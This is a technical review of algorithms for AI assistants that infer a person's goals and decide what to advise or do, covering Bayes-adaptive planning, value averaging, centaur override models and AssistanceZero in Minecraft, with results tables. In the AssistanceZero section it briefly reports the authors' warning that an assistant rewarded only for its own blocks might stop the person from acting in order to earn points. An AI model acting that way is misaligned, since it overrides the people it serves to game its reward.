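*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compares averaging values with sampling a goal and following the best policy for it. The assistant in the paper acts instead of advising. In the first of two simulated settings, a human wants one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and gives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. The assistant infers the goal from the human's actions and words, then collects keys or opens doors. In the second setting, VirtualHome, it helps with household tasks such as setting a table.

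Both rules used the same inferred probabilities, and a program played the human. In the results below, precision is the share of the forms of help the assistant chose that were among the best ones, and recall is the share of the best ones that it chose. The last two rows are relative to value averaging.

| | Gems: values | Gems: sampled goal | Household: values | Household: sampled goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
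| Precision | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Recall | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Length of the plan | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Cost to the human | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Averaging values did better on every measure. The differences were modest in the gem task, at roughly two to four times the standard errors, and much larger in the household tasks.

One gem problem shows the advantage of compromise. The human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors and only one key. The first door is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but using the key there puts the green gem out of reach. The second door leads to both gems. The assistant that averaged values opened the second door, while the one that sampled a goal opened the riskier first door 66% of the time.

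Sampling did better in the one gem problem where the assistant badly misjudged the human's goal. The human had pursued their true goal inefficiently, which misled the assistant. With value averaging, the assistant confidently gave the wrong help, whereas with sampling it sometimes picked the right goal by chance.

In these comparisons, the assistant stopped updating its belief once it began to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested value averaging with continued updates. For an assistant that inferred the goal from actions, without the instruction, continued updates raised precision in the gem task from 0.43 to 0.88. The choice between the two rules made a much smaller difference in that task, so an assistant that starts with poor information may gain more from continuing to learn than from a better rule for combining values.

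The results probably carry over partly to advice. The advantage of compromise doesn't depend on who takes the final action, but a person can refuse to open the wrong door, which would reduce the damage from a badly sampled goal. The comparison also left out the assistant's uncertainty about whether people take advice.

Dieckow and Murena did test an adviser with this kind of uncertainty, and their algorithm averages policies. At each step, the assistant

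1. draws n possible people from its belief, each with a fallback policy and acceptance parameters;
2. finds the type-optimal advising policy for each of them, by planning or from a store of earlier solutions;
3. averages the n policies and draws its advice from the average;
4. observes the person's action and updates the belief.

Drawing more people (a larger n) does not improve the advice. The assistant draws a new set at each step, so each piece of advice has the same overall probability whether n is 1 or 1,000. With n = 1, the procedure is Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step. In the small task at even odds, the person gets 0.575 points on average for any n, whereas averaging the Q-values of a large sample would give about 0.65. A larger sample would help only if the assistant chose the most common recommendation or averaged values.

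Some learning methods train a policy directly and provide no separate value for each piece of advice, which can be a practical reason to average policies instead of values. Dieckow and Murena, however, used value iteration, which produces Q-values along with the policy, so averaging values would have needed little extra work.

Dieckow and Murena tested the algorithm on a hand-built grid with areas that strongly repelled the simulated person. The assistant had to infer during the task how the person behaved unaided and how often they accepted advice. When the person accepted advice with probability 0.3 or less, the assistant did significantly better than task-optimal advice and about as well as an assistant that knew the person's parameters from the start.

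Because the assistant matched the oracle, a better combination rule also could have added little on this grid. The experiment did not compare averaging policies with averaging values. At low acceptance probabilities, the person ignores most of the advice, so occasional poor suggestions do limited harm. The choice of rule would matter more for people who usually follow the assistant's advice.

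## Choosing advice for what the response will reveal

After one refusal in the small task, an assistant using the QMDP rule assigns a probability of 1/9 to the user being a "follower" and advises L. Responses to L don't reveal the user's type, so the probability stays at 1/9 and the assistant advises L in every later round.

### Trying R again

The assistant can get out of this situation by recommending R once more and seeing what the person does, at a small expected loss. Suppose two rounds remain and, to keep the arithmetic short, the assistant learns only from the first choice in each round.

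1. Advising L in both rounds is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.000.
2. Advising R now is worth 0.44 + 0.42 × 1/9 = 0.487 in this round.
3. The person plays R with probability 1/9 × 0.9 + 8/9 × 0.2 = 0.278. The belief then rises to 0.1/0.278 = 0.36. This is above the threshold of 1/7, so the assistant recommends R again, which is worth 0.44 + 0.42 × 0.36 = 0.591.
4. The person plays L with probability 0.722. The belief then falls to 1/65, and the assistant recommends L, which is worth 0.5.
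5. The last round is therefore worth 0.278 × 0.591 + 0.722 × 0.5 = 0.525 on average.
6. The total is 0.487 + 0.525 = 1.012.

The assistant gives up 0.013 points in the first round and gains 0.025 in the second. If it also learned from the person's choice in the second state, the total would rise slightly, to 1.014. The advantage is small because the assistant has only one round to use the information. With ten rounds left, recommending R once and then keeping to whichever advice looks better is worth 5.215 points, compared with 5.000 for always recommending L.

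When more rounds remain, the assistant can also recommend R with less confidence that the user is a follower. In the last round, it must assign "follower" a probability of at least 14.3%. The threshold is 9.5% with two rounds left and 7.1% with three.

After a second refusal, a third attempt is no longer worthwhile. The belief is then 1/65, and even an acceptance would raise it only to 6.6%, which is too low to justify R in the last round. With two rounds left, a third attempt would therefore lose 0.054 points and gain nothing, because information is valuable only if some possible response would change the later advice.

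### The belief as part of the state

This calculation treats the belief as part of the state. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, each state is a pair (s, b), so "start state with belief 1/9" and "start state with belief 0.36" are different states with different values. The chance of each response is an average over types:

P(a | s, b, â) = Σ_θ b(θ) · π(a | s, â; θ)

With h steps left, the Q-value of a piece of advice is

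Qₕ(s, b, â) = Σₐ P(a | s, b, â) · [r(s, a; bᵃ) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · max_â′ Qₕ₋₁(s′, bᵃ, â′)]

Here bᵃ is the belief after the person takes action a, and r(s, a; bᵃ) is the reward averaged over the person's possible goals using that belief. With no steps left, the value is zero. This is the exact calculation from the previous section, rearranged so that the type no longer appears separately. Once the assistant has chosen its advice, the equation gives the probability of every response and Bayes' rule gives the resulting belief, so the assistant again has an ordinary MDP. In this MDP, the value of advice includes the benefit of better decisions later, made possible by what the response reveals.

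The calculation is difficult because each sequence of advice and responses can produce a different belief. De Peuter and Kaski's trip planner can make about 100 suggestions, and the person has about 100 possible responses. Looking only two suggestions ahead means considering about 100 million sequences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the general form of the equation and calls it computationally intractable.

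Worst-case results support this. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites results showing that, for planning over beliefs in general, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps and undecidable over an infinite number, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problem is also PSPACE-complete, even though the hidden goal stays fixed, as a person's type does in advising.

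Even one decision can be intractable if the evidence is hard to interpret. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves that this can happen with few actions and few possible signals, as long as no action is best in every state. For an adviser, the signal is the person's response. An architect's redrawing of a floor plan could have many explanations, so it is harder to interpret than a click on "accept".

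### Sampling a type for each simulation

De Peuter and Kaski approximate the Bayes-adaptive values with a tree search. They extend an algorithm from Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, which handles unknown transition probabilities, so that it can also handle unknown rewards. The tree branches at each piece of advice and again at each state that could follow. In every simulation, the planner

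1. draws one type, with its goal and biases, from the current belief;
2. moves down the tree, choosing advice at each point and simulating how a person of that type would respond;
3. adds up the rewards according to that type's goal and updates the average value of each piece of advice it tried.

In the second step, it chooses the advice with the highest value of

Q + c · √(log N / n)

where Q is the average value so far, N is the number of simulations that have reached this point in the tree, and n is the number that tried this advice there. The constant c controls the weight of the second term, which favours advice the planner has rarely tried. A good suggestion can therefore recover from a few unlucky simulations. At the end, the assistant gives the advice with the highest average value.

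Sampling has the same effect as Bayes' rule, so the planner never applies the rule inside the tree. Suppose it runs 900 simulations of the small task, starting with a belief of 1/9 that the person is a follower and advising them to play R. On average, 100 of the sampled people are followers, of whom 90 play R. The other 800 are sceptics, of whom 160 play R. The person is therefore a follower in 90 of the 250 simulations that continue after R, or 36%, which is the updated belief that Bayes' rule gives.

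The planner then chooses the next advice using one average over all 250 simulations. Unlike the QMDP rule, it can't give followers and sceptics different advice, because they have behaved identically so far.

Guez and colleagues prove that their search converges to the best possible policy as the number of simulations grows without limit. De Peuter and Kaski ran 750,000 simulations for each suggestion in the day-trip task but looked only two suggestions ahead and counted everything after that as zero. Their planner could therefore credit a suggestion for what it revealed only if that improved the next suggestion. Each simulated trip still took about ten hours of processor time, or roughly 20 minutes per suggestion over 30 interactions. In the inventory task, which has fewer states, they could look four suggestions ahead.

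They had also considered Thompson sampling but rejected it because the resulting advice varies too much from one draw to the next.

### Simulated trips and inventories

For the day-trip experiment, De Peuter and Kaski simulated 75 people, about half of whom had the anchoring bias. Each person started with an empty itinerary and could add or remove places, up to a limit of 12 hours. A trip's value depended on how much the person would enjoy the places and how willing they were to pay for admission.

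The researchers compared having the adviser with having no help and with using three systems that took over the planning. The first system watched the person plan for a while and inferred their goal, and the second asked them to compare pairs of trips. The third normally acted by itself but could hand control back to the person when it was unsure. The researchers counted each action or answer from the person as one interaction.

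From 18 interactions onward, people with the adviser had significantly better trips than those in any comparison group. The adviser was slower at the start because it had to persuade the person to add each place, while the automated systems could fill the itinerary themselves. A hybrid that could either advise or change the trip directly was ahead from 8 interactions onward. The hybrid could also add distant places that an anchored person would have refused to consider, but the person could not stop it from making a bad change.

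The adviser learned slightly more about people's goals than the automated systems did, but De Peuter and Kaski think the difference was too small to explain why the adviser did better. They give more weight to the person's ability to ignore bad suggestions.

In the inventory experiment, 20 simulated people each decided how much of three products to make over 50 steps. Unsold stock cost money to store, and running out lost future business. The figures below are average total rewards and their standard errors, with later rewards discounted.

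| Help | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 ± 11.7 |
| Automation that could hand back control | 163.1 ± 8.7 |
| Automation after watching the person for 10 steps | 165.6 ± 9.0 |
| Advice and automation combined | 175.0 ± 8.3 |
| Advice | 185.5 ± 8.5 |
| Automation that knew the true reward | 187.6 ± 7.6 |

Advice did almost as well as automation with perfect information about what the person wanted, but only if the person made all 50 decisions. If they wanted to make very few, it was best to automate immediately, using only the prior. The hybrid was best from 19 interactions until the very end, when advice alone overtook it.

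De Peuter and Kaski also tested assistants that assumed a fixed bias instead of inferring it. In the day-trip task, one assumed nobody was anchored and another assumed everybody was. Both did significantly worse than the full adviser after 11 interactions. Before that, the bias made little difference, because an attractive place nearby was a good suggestion for everyone. The full adviser needed only two interactions to identify with 95% accuracy whether a person was anchored.

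In the inventory task, assuming that everyone was pessimistic about demand gave 173.3 points, assuming no bias gave 175.5, and assuming optimism gave 179.9. Inferring the bias was significantly better than all three, but even the worst assumption kept 80% of its improvement over no help. Most of the benefit came from adapting the advice to the person's goal.

These experiments don't show how much the planner gained by anticipating what it would learn, because no comparison system made the same inferences but ignored the information value of each suggestion. Every person was also simulated with the same response model that the assistant used to predict them.

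### Why a likely refusal can be the most informative response

Zhu and colleagues examine what an assistant can learn from each proposal about ρ, which sets how strongly the effort of checking a change counts against it. To find out which distance reveals most, they use Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a response's probability is to a small change in a parameter:

I(d) = κ² · g(d)² · p(d) · [1 − p(d)]

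p(d) is the probability of acceptance at distance d. The factor g(d)² grows with distance, because people who differ in ρ react almost identically to a tiny change. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when acceptance and refusal are equally likely and approaches zero when the response is nearly certain.

With the settings from the earlier illustration (κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d² and a gain equal to the distance), the values are:

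| Distance | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

The proposal at distance 3 is three times as informative as the one at distance 2, even though the person will probably refuse it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative distance always has an acceptance probability below one half, as long as the effort of checking keeps growing with distance and eventually outgrows the gain. Where acceptance and refusal are equally likely, p(1 − p) is at its peak and barely changes with distance, while g(d)² is still rising, so a slightly more distant proposal is more informative. Any closer proposal that the person would probably accept has a smaller p(1 − p) and a smaller g(d)².

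This result is about learning ρ, and a different proposal may be best for learning a person's goal. The most informative proposal is also not necessarily the best one to make. Zhu and colleagues show that a response that barely changes the assistant's belief can have only a small effect on the value of later advice. But a response that changes the belief a lot can also have little effect, because the assistant could learn ρ very precisely and still recommend the same thing.

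### What anticipating the response adds

Their planner therefore accounts for information indirectly. For each possible first proposal, it computes the belief after acceptance and after refusal, finds the best second proposal in each case, and averages the results. This is the Bayes-adaptive calculation cut off after two steps. Each decision required evaluating up to about 1.5 million combinations, in a task with only 19 possible designs.

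That task is a short corridor leading to four branches. The person wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant has to identify which one and can make five proposals. With the effort parameter at ρ = 0.30, jumping from the start to the end of the correct branch would gain the person 9.5 points but carry an effort penalty of 10.8, so they would accept only 21% of the time. They would accept a jump to the middle of that branch 67% of the time, and from there a jump to the end 94% of the time.

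Assistants that looked one step ahead kept proposing the distant ends, while the two-step planner proposed intermediate points. The planner's first guess at the branch was usually wrong, and people accepted only 17.5% of its first proposals. But it reached the right end in 51.5% of 200 simulated episodes, compared with 21.5% for a one-step assistant that also learned each person's ρ.

Zhu and colleagues built a second task, with two possible goals and only two proposals, to isolate the value of anticipating what a response would reveal. The right goal is worth 5 points and the wrong one 4. People would accept the right goal 95% of the time and the wrong one 88% of the time, so their response reveals little about which they prefer. On the way to each goal is a "probe", an intermediate design worth 1 point if it leads to the right goal and −3 if it leads to the wrong one. People would accept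 the right probe 62% of the time and the wrong one only 3% of the time.

The full planner was compared with one that also looked two steps ahead but planned its second proposal as if it would learn nothing from the first response. Both planners updated their beliefs after real responses.

| Planner | Corridor: success | Corridor: final value | Probe task: success | Probe task: final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
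| One step ahead | 0.215 | 2.84 | 0.550 | 4.53 |
| Two steps ahead, belief held fixed while planning | 0.765 | 7.60 | 0.555 | 4.54 |
| Two steps ahead, belief changes with each response | 0.515 | 5.62 | 0.815 | 4.73 |
| Two steps ahead, true type known | 0.990 | 9.41 | 0.995 | 4.98 |

In the probe task, the full planner always started with a probe and the other two never did. This raised success by 26 percentage points, clear evidence that anticipating a response can change the advice and improve the outcome. But the final value rose by only 0.19 points, or 4%, because the wrong goal was nearly as good as the right one. When the wrong probe was worth −1 instead of −3, the response revealed too little, so the planner stopped using probes and its success rate was close to that of the others.

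The results were less favourable in the corridor, where the planner that held its belief fixed beat the full planner by 25 percentage points, a comparison Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix. They attribute this to proposals in the corridor producing informative responses anyway, which makes planning for information partly redundant. Redundancy would explain why the full planner had no advantage, but it doesn't explain why it did worse.

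Two features of the experiment might explain the loss. The planner looked only two proposals ahead although it had five to make, so it may have chosen proposals that made sense only if the episode ended early. The assistant also considered users with ρ from 0.01 to 0.36, while every user in this comparison had ρ = 0.30. Planning that is best on average across that range can do badly for users near one end. A Bayes-adaptive planner is guaranteed to be at least as good as the alternatives only if it plans to the end of the episode and its prior matches the users being advised.

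At ρ = 0.18, where proposals were easier to check, the full planner never did better than the stronger of two one-step assistants. Its advantage at ρ = 0.30 shrank as the shared corridor became more valuable, because simple proposals that suited everyone were then good enough.

### When the assistant acts unless overruled

A different arrangement lets the assistant carry out its chosen action unless the person, who sees it first, replaces it with one of their own. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) uses the term "centaur" for a human and an AI system that act as one decision-maker in this way. Replacing the assistant's action takes the person effort c, which the assistant does not know.

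In their main model, the person overrules the assistant if

V(s) − Q(s, a) > c

where V(s) is the value of the person's own best plan and Q(s, a) is the value of starting with the assistant's action a. Both values come from the person's view of the task, which may be biased. The person also assumes that the assistant will agree with them from the next step onwards. Each response is therefore evidence about both their bias and c, and the assistant's problem becomes Bayes-adaptive planning with the person as part of the hidden state.

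In one simulation, a person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but can't resist a doughnut shop on the way. The person values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. With k = 7.5, a reward one step away is worth only 12% as much as an immediate one, so the person prefers a nearby doughnut to a better meal later. The assistant can drive the direct route past the shop or take a detour that adds two steps.

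- If c is 0.2 or less, the person overrules the assistant whenever they disagree, and they end up with a doughnut.
- If c is between 0.21 and 0.4, they overrule the direct route but accept the detour, since saving two steps isn't worth the effort of objecting.
- If c is above 0.4, the assistant can take the direct route without being overruled.

In the middle case, the assistant tries the direct route, learns from the objection and takes the detour in later episodes. A single refusal is very informative here because this person's response involves no randomness.

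Çelikok and colleagues also simulated a person who greatly overestimated the chance that some moves would fail. The assistant identified this bias within about 10 of the 100 steps and earned more than either the person alone or an assistant that ignored the person's views. When the assistant held the mistaken view instead, it learned from being overruled to act much as the person would.

The assistant has influence in this arrangement because objecting takes effort. Someone with a high c might accept a bad action for the same reason they accept the detour. With ordinary advice, a person who does nothing keeps their own plan, so inertia gives some protection against a bad suggestion.

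Sometimes the person, rather than the assistant, needs the information. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that should collect only good rocks. The assistant knows that the rover's sensor is accurate at a distance, but the person thinks it is unreliable. After one measurement, the assistant is confident that a rock is good, but the person still refuses to collect it. Repeated measurements would eventually persuade them but could take longer than driving to every rock.

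### When the person acts to reveal their goal

So far, the person has not tried to help the assistant learn. If they do, looking one step ahead can be enough. QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the current step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of tasks in which this assumption is correct because the person's next action reveals their goal.

In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants B could start with either position, so a robot that expects people to consider only the building task assumes that they choose at random. If the robot's belief in A is b and the human puts a block at the side, the belief rises to

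2b / (1 + b)

If b starts at 0.25, it rises only to 0.4. The robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts its block on top, which completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants A cannot get it.

The robot can solve this by expecting the human to consider how it will interpret their action. A person who wants B loses nothing by starting on top, which makes their goal clear. If the person instead places a block at the side, the robot can conclude that they want A, whatever it believed before. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that this reasoning gives the best possible result for the whole task if each goal has its own revealing actions and the person gives up nothing by taking them. The computation is also fast, since its time grows only in proportion to the number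 of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions.

The proof assumes that people always choose the best option, however small its advantage. This is a strong assumption, because the gain from signaling can be tiny. Suppose b is 0.1 and the human imagines a robot that usually follows its belief but sometimes makes mistakes. If the imagined robot makes mistakes often (a choice parameter β of 1), a person who wants B gains about 0.2 points from starting on top. If it is more reliable (β = 5), the gain falls to about 0.003 points, on a task worth 2. A real person might not notice a gain that small, although they might still start on top because it seems clearer.

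A robot that expects signals can also do harm if people don't send them. Suppose b is 0.1 and people choose at random between equally good positions. Nine in ten people want B, and half of those put their block at the side, so the robot builds the wrong shape 45% of the time. A robot that expects no signals always builds B, which is wrong only 10% of the time.

An adviser could use the same idea if the person had several equally good ways to respond. The architect could choose the change that best shows what she wants, if she knows how the assistant will interpret it. The follower and the sceptic can't do this, because in the response model they accept advice with a fixed probability and have no reason to care what the assistant concludes.

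## Learning the values with neural networks

The small task needs a table of only eight Q-values, one for each combination of two states, two types and two pieces of advice. Realistic tasks can have more combinations than a computer could store, and planning over beliefs multiplies them again. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, can replace the table. A training program changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of target values. The trained network also gives values for combinations that never came up in training, but these may be wrong.

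Designs differ mainly in what the network receives about the person: one estimate of their type, the whole belief, or the raw interaction history.

### A single estimate of the type

Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, consider an AI system that can observe rewards during development but not after deployment. With a new user, it sees only the user's actions, so it has to estimate the user's type from them and rely on what it learned earlier about similar users. The system acts alongside the user, who behaves the same whatever the system does. An adviser could use the same method if its actions were suggestions and a response model predicted how each type of user would respond to them.

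AdaptPool, one of two proposed algorithms, computes and stores the best policy for each of a set of training types. After deployment, it estimates the user's type and follows the policy stored for the nearest training type.

AdaptDQN replaces the stored policies with one network, whose inputs are the state and the estimated type and whose outputs are the Q-values of all the actions. The system takes the action with the highest output. The training loop is:

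1. Draw a type θ at random from the training types.
2. Find the best policy for that type and compute Q(s, a; θ) for every state and action with the Bellman equation.
3. Run one episode with that type, adjusting the weights w to reduce the squared error [Q(s, a; θ) − Q_w(s, θ, a)]².
4. Repeat until the network stops improving.

"DQN" stands for deep Q-network, a method that normally estimates its own targets from experience. AdaptDQN uses exact targets, which require solving the whole task for every training type. The network therefore saves storage and estimates values for types between the training types, but it doesn't make it possible to solve larger tasks.

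Ghosh and colleagues tested both algorithms in a game on a 5 × 5 grid with two kinds of fruit. A type consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, measuring how much the user likes or dislikes each fruit. The system earns points by collecting fruit the user likes and loses points for getting in the user's way. With 625 states, 5 actions and 81 training types, a full table would have 253,125 Q-values. The network has only about 6,000 weights, but it took about 50 million iterations to train.

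The test covered 441 types, including many not in the training set. In the worst case over these types, both algorithms lost significantly less than three systems that did not adapt. One followed the best policy for a random type, one had the best average result, and one used the regret rule to choose a single policy for everybody. The last two kept out of the user's way but also avoided both fruits, so they did not help users who wanted fruit. AdaptPool did better with a finer set of training types.

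The type estimates were sometimes far off, usually because different types behaved alike. Both algorithms still did much better than the fixed policies in these cases. The system can confuse two such types and still predict what the user will do, but the confusion can lead it to pursue the wrong rewards. How much that matters depends on the task.

A single estimate of the user's type also leaves out how uncertain the system is. If one in five users in the small task is a follower, the average acceptance probability is 0.34. A network that receives 0.34 as the type should value advising R at 0.446 and recommend L, but advising R is worth 0.524. Giving the network the most probable type, the sceptic, leads to the same mistake.

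### How much an error in the type can cost

Ghosh and colleagues also give a limit on the loss from acting on a slightly wrong type. If the estimate is within a distance ε of the true type, the formula is

loss ≤ ε · k · r_max / (1 − γ) + I · √(2mε) · r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward in one step. The constant k (α in the paper) measures how fast rewards change from one type to the next, and m (β in the paper) measures how fast the user's behaviour changes. The influence I, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next.

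The first term covers mistakes about rewards, which add up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The second covers mistakes about behaviour. It contains the square of 1 − γ because a wrong prediction can occur at any step and affect all the rewards that follow.

Suppose ε = 0.01, k = m = 1, I = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1. The terms are 0.1 and 1.41, so the loss is at most about 1.5 out of a possible 10.

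The published reward term should be twice as large, because an error in the type can make the chosen policy look better than it is and, at the same time, make the best policy look worse. Suppose two options pay 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ at every step, whatever the user does. If θ is 0.0099 and the system estimates −0.0001, it chooses the second option and loses 0.0198 per step, or 0.198 in total. The published formula gives a limit of only 0.1, since I is 0. The limit of 1.5 in the main example still holds, because the behaviour term is slightly larger than it needs to be. With both terms recalculated, the total is 0.2 + 1.27 = 1.47.

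For AdaptPool, ε is the estimation error plus the distance to the nearest stored type, so storing more types helps only until the estimation error dominates. The behaviour term depends on the square root of ε, so making that term ten times smaller requires making ε a hundred times smaller.

The formula's limit is too loose to be useful for most advising tasks. When the person takes every action, I is often close to 1, and the same numbers then give a limit of 14.2 points out of a possible 10. Raising γ to 0.99, the value in the fruit game, while keeping I at 0.1 gives a limit of 142 out of 100. The formula does show that errors about people matter more in long tasks where the person has a lot of control.

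### The whole belief

A system that uses the whole belief can distinguish a population in which one person in five is a follower from one in which everybody has α = 0.34, but it needs a larger input. A belief over the 1,152 types in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* is a list of 1,152 probabilities.

One way to keep the problem small is to use the belief only to choose among complete policies. *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots* (Görür, Rosman and Albayrak, 2019) does this without a neural network, for a simulated robot that helps a worker inspect and store products from a conveyor belt. Workers differ in expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to collaborate. The researchers randomly varied the probabilities in a hand-built model of a worker, solved each version and stored the resulting policies. They then measured how well each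 policy worked with each type of worker, in trials where the type was known. With a new worker, the robot uses these results and its belief about the worker's type to pick a policy for the next task, then watches the worker and updates the belief.

AdaptPool later used a similar library but selected from it with a single estimate. In Görür and colleagues' simulations, switching between policies worked better than using the single policy that turned out best. However, the robot can only choose policies in the library. If each policy suits only one kind of worker, none may be a good compromise.

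Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, study a system that only gives advice. Their person has an internal state, such as self-confidence or openness to suggestions, which can change over time. The condition of the machine or road they are dealing with may also be partly hidden. Dave and colleagues prove that the adviser loses nothing by keeping one belief about the person and another about the system, and choosing the advice with the highest Q-value given both. With 100 possible internal states and 100 system states, it can track 200 probabilities instead of 10,000. (The published equations print "min" where they should say "max".)

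Their formula for updating the belief about the person uses the old belief, the advice and the next observation of the system, but omits the person's action. In the small task, the person's refusal is what distinguishes a sceptic from a follower. Adding the person's action to the formula fixes this, and the main result still holds.

### A learned summary of the history

The adviser often has no list of internal states from which to compute a belief. Dave and colleagues train two networks to learn a summary of the history to use in place of the belief. An encoder reads the history step by step and updates a short list of numbers. A decoder uses these numbers and a possible piece of advice to predict what the person will do. Training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the responses in past data. The numbers don't need predefined meanings, so they can represent trust, fatigue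 or something without a name.

The adviser then plans with Q-values over summaries instead of beliefs. If the predicted probabilities of the person's actions are always within ε of the true ones (measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), the loss is at most

4ε · [r_max + Σₜ γᵗ · (V_max + r_max)]

where V_max is the highest value the planner can assign and the sum runs over the later steps. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and a long task, V_max is 10 and the limit is 4 points out of a possible 10. Predictions that are wrong by one percentage point could thus cost 40% of the reward in the worst case.

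Like the belief formula, the paper's encoder does not take the person's actions as input. It can make up for this only if the next observation reveals what the person did. The paper's numerical example avoids the problem by using a hand-picked summary, which consists of the latest observation and whether the person followed each of the last two pieces of advice. In this example, only the decoder is a trained network.

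In that example, an operator runs a machine that gradually fails. The adviser can recommend producing, inspecting, a small repair or a major repair. The operator never bothers with small repairs when motivated and carries on producing instead. After a major repair, they lose motivation for one step and almost always just produce. The adviser learned to predict this behaviour from 10,000 simulated runs, and a standard planner then computed its advice. The average total rewards over 20 steps were:

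| Rewards in the task | Advice that models the operator | Advice that assumes obedience | The same obedient plan, carried out exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.47 | 0.73 | 26.49 |
| Large penalty for small repairs | 14.78 | 2.87 | 25.61 |
| Higher rewards for producing and inspecting | 38.07 | 38.01 | 45.43 |

Modelling the operator made a large difference in the first two cases and none in the third, where the operator already tended to do much of what the task rewarded. Even good advice made up for only part of the loss caused by the operator's habits.

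### Learning directly from the history

A network can also go straight from the history to the Q-values, without anyone calculating a belief. This works because a network trained to minimize squared error learns averages. Imagine training one on 500 simulated followers and 500 simulated sceptics who are all told to play R. On average, 50 followers and 400 sceptics refuse. If the assistant advises R again in the next round, these 450 people earn an average of

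(50 × 0.86 + 400 × 0.44) / 450 = 0.487

Bayes' rule gave this same value after one refusal. The network learns it without any explicit types, because the people who share a history include each type in the right proportion.

The mixture of simulated people therefore acts as the prior. If real users include far more followers than the training set did, the values will be wrong, and the designer has to train the network again. If the network took the belief as an input, the designer could change the starting probabilities instead.

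*Assistance Zero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the history in this way in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to list, whereas earlier work of this kind had fewer than 20 goals. The assistant places and breaks blocks itself, earning a point for each correct block and losing one for each mistake.

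Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. The network reads the history and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a prediction of the person's next action;
- a prediction of the finished house, as a probability for each type of block at each location.

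The last output replaces the belief over goals. It consists of 11,000 probabilities, one for each of 10 types of block at each of 1,100 locations. It treats the locations separately, so it can represent that each block of a wall is equally likely to be stone or wood, but not that all the blocks will be the same material. The network can make up for much of this by changing its prediction for the entire wall after the person places one stone block.

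The search uses these outputs to compute a Q-value for each action after a given history. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the steps in its appendix. In each simulation, the search

1. picks the assistant action with the highest sum of its current Q-value and a bonus for actions that the network favours but the search has rarely tried;
2. draws the person's action from the network's prediction;
3. adds the expected reward, averaged over the predicted houses;
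4. continues until it reaches a history it has not yet examined, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward;
5. updates the Q-values of the actions that led there.

Each simulated response becomes part of the history, so it changes the predicted house and the assistant's later choices. The search can therefore value an action for what the response will reveal, as the tree search over types does. The network also estimates the value of later steps, so the search doesn't have to ignore everything after two suggestions.

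Training alternates between using this search to play and updating the network. The program has access to the true house during training and rewards the network for predicting it. An extra term limits how quickly these predictions change, because without it the network tended to overfit to the houses it had most recently trained on.

### Results in Minecraft

The quality of an assistant trained this way depends on how realistic its simulated people are. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of them. Two models that tried to maximize reward predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas people finished 42%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with search and finished 44% in five minutes.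 The imitation models also have a memory, so one model can represent a mixture of builders with different levels of skill. The model therefore still includes types that differ in more than their goal, but it doesn't label them.

The main comparison used 1,000 episodes with houses that were not in the training set, and an imitation model acted as the person. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm that learns a policy directly from rewards, without separate predictions of the house or the person.

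| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero, with search | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, network only | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy rewards. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from acting in order to earn the points itself.

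Searching after training did not improve the results. The Q-values mattered during training, but the finished assistant could act on the network's first output alone. In a separate comparison in *AssistanceZero*, removing the network's memory, the part that carries information from one step to the next, cut the assistant's share of the house from 25% to about zero.

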